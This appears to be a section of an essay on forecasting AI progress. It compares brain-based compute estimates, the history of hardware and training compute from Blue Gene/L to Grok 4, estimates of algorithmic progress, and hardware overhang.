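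### Yudkowsky's objection to biological estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky went further than Lanier in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, arguing that the brain's computing power is almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. He compared the method to predicting that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. That prediction would be baseless because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thought the same was true of computation. Until somebody knows what program a human-level AI will run, forecasters can't use the brain's operations per second to estimate how many that program needs.

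Yudkowsky accepted that more computing power makes AI easier to build, because developers can use it to make up for what they don't understand. If they understood more, they would need less computing power. The date when AI can be built therefore depends on both computing power and understanding, which change at the same time, and the hardware trend describes only computing power.

Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's method but expected AI sooner than she did, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute. His objection therefore doesn't imply that AI is far away.

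Several readers thought he had been unfair to Moravec, whose date of 2010 was only for the hardware. Cotra's defenders replied that she hadn't assumed an AI would use computation the way a brain does, and that she had spread her probabilities over a huge range.

On this view, biological estimates are mainly useful as limits. A forecaster can doubt that a program with less computing power than an insect's brain will match a person, and can also doubt that developers will need much more computation than evolution used.

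The comparison with energy also overlooks that developers have repeatedly improved neural networks by training larger ones on more data, which takes more computation. They have no similar reason to think that using more power makes a chip's programs more intelligent. Computation is therefore evidence about what AI can do, even if the brain is a poor guide to how much is needed.

Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against precise dates. The medians for Cotra's anchors range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, so her central date depends heavily on the weights she gave them, which she had to choose by judgement. Limits that far apart can rule out some extreme forecasts, but they can't show whether 2035 or 2055 is more likely.

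### What was missing in 2005

Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in June 2005, but broadly capable language models didn't appear until fifteen years later, with GPT-3 and its successors. The delay counts against anyone who expected AI as soon as the largest computer was fast enough, but Moravec had not expected this. In 2004 he wrote that the fastest supercomputers weren't available for robotics. His own company's vehicles used about a billion operations a second, which he compared to a guppy's brain.

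Still, it's useful to ask what AI researchers could have done with Blue Gene/L. The table shows how long the machine would have taken to train some later neural networks at its Linpack speed of 1.37 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

| Network | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on Blue Gene/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | at most 1.6 × 10^18 | about 3 hours |
| First large transformer | 2017 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 2 days |
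| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 69 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 116,000 years |

These times are optimistic, because Linpack suits a supercomputer better than training would have. But even at a tenth of the Linpack speed, training the first two networks would have taken less than a month.

AlexNet convinced many researchers that deep learning worked. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the network to recognise objects in photographs, using two Nvidia gaming cards for five or six days. The table's figure assumes that both cards ran at their peak speed for all six days.

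The hardware for AlexNet existed in 2005, but its training data did not. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, which other researchers had paid people online to label and had begun to publish only in 2009. It also used better methods. Hinton later gave four reasons why neural networks had disappointed for so long: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose poor starting values for the networks' parameters, and they used the wrong kind of nonlinear function. The last two were easy to fix once somebody knew how.

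Cheap hardware helped researchers find those fixes. By 2012 a graduate student could test an unfashionable idea on two gaming cards, while hardly anyone could have reserved the world's fastest computer to do so. AlexNet's training could have taken up to a century at the 500 MIPS that Moravec said AI programs had in 1998, counting each instruction as one FLOP. Digital cameras, cheap storage and the web also made a collection like ImageNet possible. This history fits Moravec's view that researchers make progress on computers they can afford, but it doesn't show that the ideas had to come as soon as the computers were affordable.

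The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a better example of a missing method. Earlier language networks read a text one word at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, processes all the words of a training passage at once and learns how strongly each word bears on the others. Blue Gene/L could have trained their larger model in a couple of days, so the computing power for a single run was available twelve years before the design was published. But the design was attractive largely because it suited the parallel arithmetic of GPUs, so researchers had less reason to look for one like it before GPUs became common.

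The main obstacle to building GPT-3 in the mid-2000s was the computation needed to train it. Even with the transformer and enough text, training it on the fastest computer of 2005 would have taken most of a lifetime. Text was less of a problem, at least for Google, which announced in 2006 that it had counted word sequences in a trillion words from the web, several times as much text as GPT-3 trained on.

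Outsiders estimate that GPT-3's training run cost about $5 million. If computing per dollar doubled every 2 to 2.5 years over the previous 15 years, the same run would have cost $320 million to $900 million in 2005. No company would have spent that on a method that hadn't yet worked on a small scale. Cheaper computing therefore made GPT-3 affordable, and the cheaper experiments along the way gave OpenAI reason to think the run would be worth the money.

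In 1998 Moravec expected supercomputers at a factory to learn from large sets of examples under human supervision, and the results to be copied into many robots with much smaller computers. Companies now do something similar with language models, training them once and running copies for millions of users. But Moravec's comparison between a brain and a computer left out the computation needed for training.

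### What AI systems can do in 2026

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. Many of these problems would take an expert days or longer.

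Open-ended research has been harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and newer models may do better. Still, these cases suggest that running an experiment and deciding what would make it convincing are separate skills.

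A comparison based on total FLOP/s can't predict an uneven result like this. Moravec tried to predict which skills would come first. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computing power would slowly flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Mathematics has come before most physical work, as he expected. But fluent conversation came before expert mathematics, although he would presumably have put conversation near the top with social interaction.

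Data is a likely reason. The web contains trillions of words in which people explain, argue and chat, but no comparable record of the forces a hand applies when it ties a shoelace. In mathematics, a program can also often check an answer, so developers can give a model practice without waiting for a person to mark it.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023. It fitted a curve relating how well each model predicted text to the computation used to train it, allowing for methods to improve over time. The computation needed for a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which is an improvement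 of a little under threefold a year (roughly 1.8-fold to 5-fold).

How well a model predicts text is only a rough guide to what it can do. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues instead used scores on many tests, and put the models and tests on a single scale of ability and difficulty. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

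The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's institute is now called, produced a still higher estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. MIRI measured how quickly developers can match an ability that others have already achieved. This is easier than reaching a new level, partly because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers. The rate may therefore be right for reproducing existing abilities but much too high for progress in the best models.

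The table applies each rate to the five years between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and the results differ widely. The last column shows how much computation it would have taken to match Grok 4's training run with 2020 methods.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020 terms (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | about 3-fold | 240-fold | 10^29 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6-fold | 7,800-fold | 4 × 10^30 |
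| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 1 million-fold | 5 × 10^32 |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 780 million-fold | 4 × 10^35 |

Cotra stated her requirements in terms of 2020 methods, so they should be compared with this column. Her median for the short-horizon anchor was 10^31 FLOP. At threefold or sixfold a year, Grok 4 falls short of that median. At 16-fold, Grok 4 used 50 times the median, and at 60-fold it also passed the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Grok 4 did not transform the economy, so either the MIRI rates don't apply to the best models or those two anchors are too low.

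### Gains that appear only at large scale

The table applies the same multiplier for algorithmic progress to every training run, but in practice some methods help large runs much more than small ones. Suppose an old and a new method do equally well with 10^15 FLOP, and each time the new method uses ten times as much computation, the old one needs 20 times as much to match it. The new method's advantage then doubles with every tenfold increase. After eight increases, at 10^23 FLOP, it is 256 times as efficient, though a test at 10^15 FLOP would have shown no difference.

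*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that this happened with the transformer. Earlier work implied that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models to measure their contributions, which explained less than a tenfold gain. Improvements they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten. They then trained transformers and an older kind of network at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. When they extrapolated to the largest training runs, the known improvements explained a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the transformer.

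Because of this, a forecaster can't cleanly divide progress into hardware and software. The transformer would have been far less useful if training runs had stayed small, and much of the extra hardware would have been wasted if researchers had kept the older networks. Multiplying fivefold yearly growth in training compute by a threefold gain from algorithms gives a 15-fold increase in what some researchers call effective compute. But if training compute stopped growing, the gain from algorithms would probably shrink too.

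Larger computers may also help researchers find better algorithms. In 2013 Katja Grace compared progress in six areas, including chess, factoring large numbers and physics simulations, and found that algorithms had contributed about 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Hanson later suggested that the rates were similar because faster hardware let researchers test more algorithms. That would partly support the view he had questioned in 1998. Grace's six areas may be unrepresentative, since people have less reason to study algorithms that stopped improving long ago.

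### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when computers are already powerful enough for some task but nobody has the software to do it. This can happen even when the computers are busy, because a more efficient program could do much more on the same chips.

The clearest evidence is from chess. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 forum post, estimated that the modern chess program Stockfish could have matched Kasparov in 1994 on an ordinary desktop computer. The computer's chip ran at 100 million cycles a second and completed at most about one instruction per cycle, or 100 MIPS. Three years later, Deep Blue needed the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, so Stockfish would have needed at least 30,000 times less computing power.

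But Stockfish would have been hard to write in 1994. Its developers improve it by playing enormous numbers of test games on volunteers' computers and keeping the changes that win. The finished program runs on an old desktop, but developing it took far more computing than that desktop could supply. So there can be a hardware overhang for running a program even when there is too little computing to discover it. The same was probably true of neural networks in 2005, when one supercomputer could have trained AlexNet in an afternoon but few researchers had enough computing for the experiments that led to it.

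Whether an overhang exists for human-level AI depends on how much computing power it takes to match a brain. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is roughly right, the overhang is very large, since Colossus 2 could run a great many brains but runs nothing equivalent to one. If a brain needs 10^22 FLOP/s, there is no overhang.

AI companies' spending is some evidence against a large overhang that they could easily use. They have increased spending on training 3.5-fold a year, which would make little sense if they expected better software alone to give the same results. But methods need only a third or a sixth as much computation each year, which implies that today's chips could do far more with the software of a few years from now. This kind of overhang exists as long as algorithms keep improving, and companies use it up gradually.

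A sudden release would require one discovery that made existing chips thousands of times more useful. The transformer eventually brought an improvement of roughly that size, but only as training runs grew over several years. In chess, the overhang of 1994 took about two decades to use up. A faster change is still possible, especially since AI systems can now do some of the engineering, but it would have little precedent.
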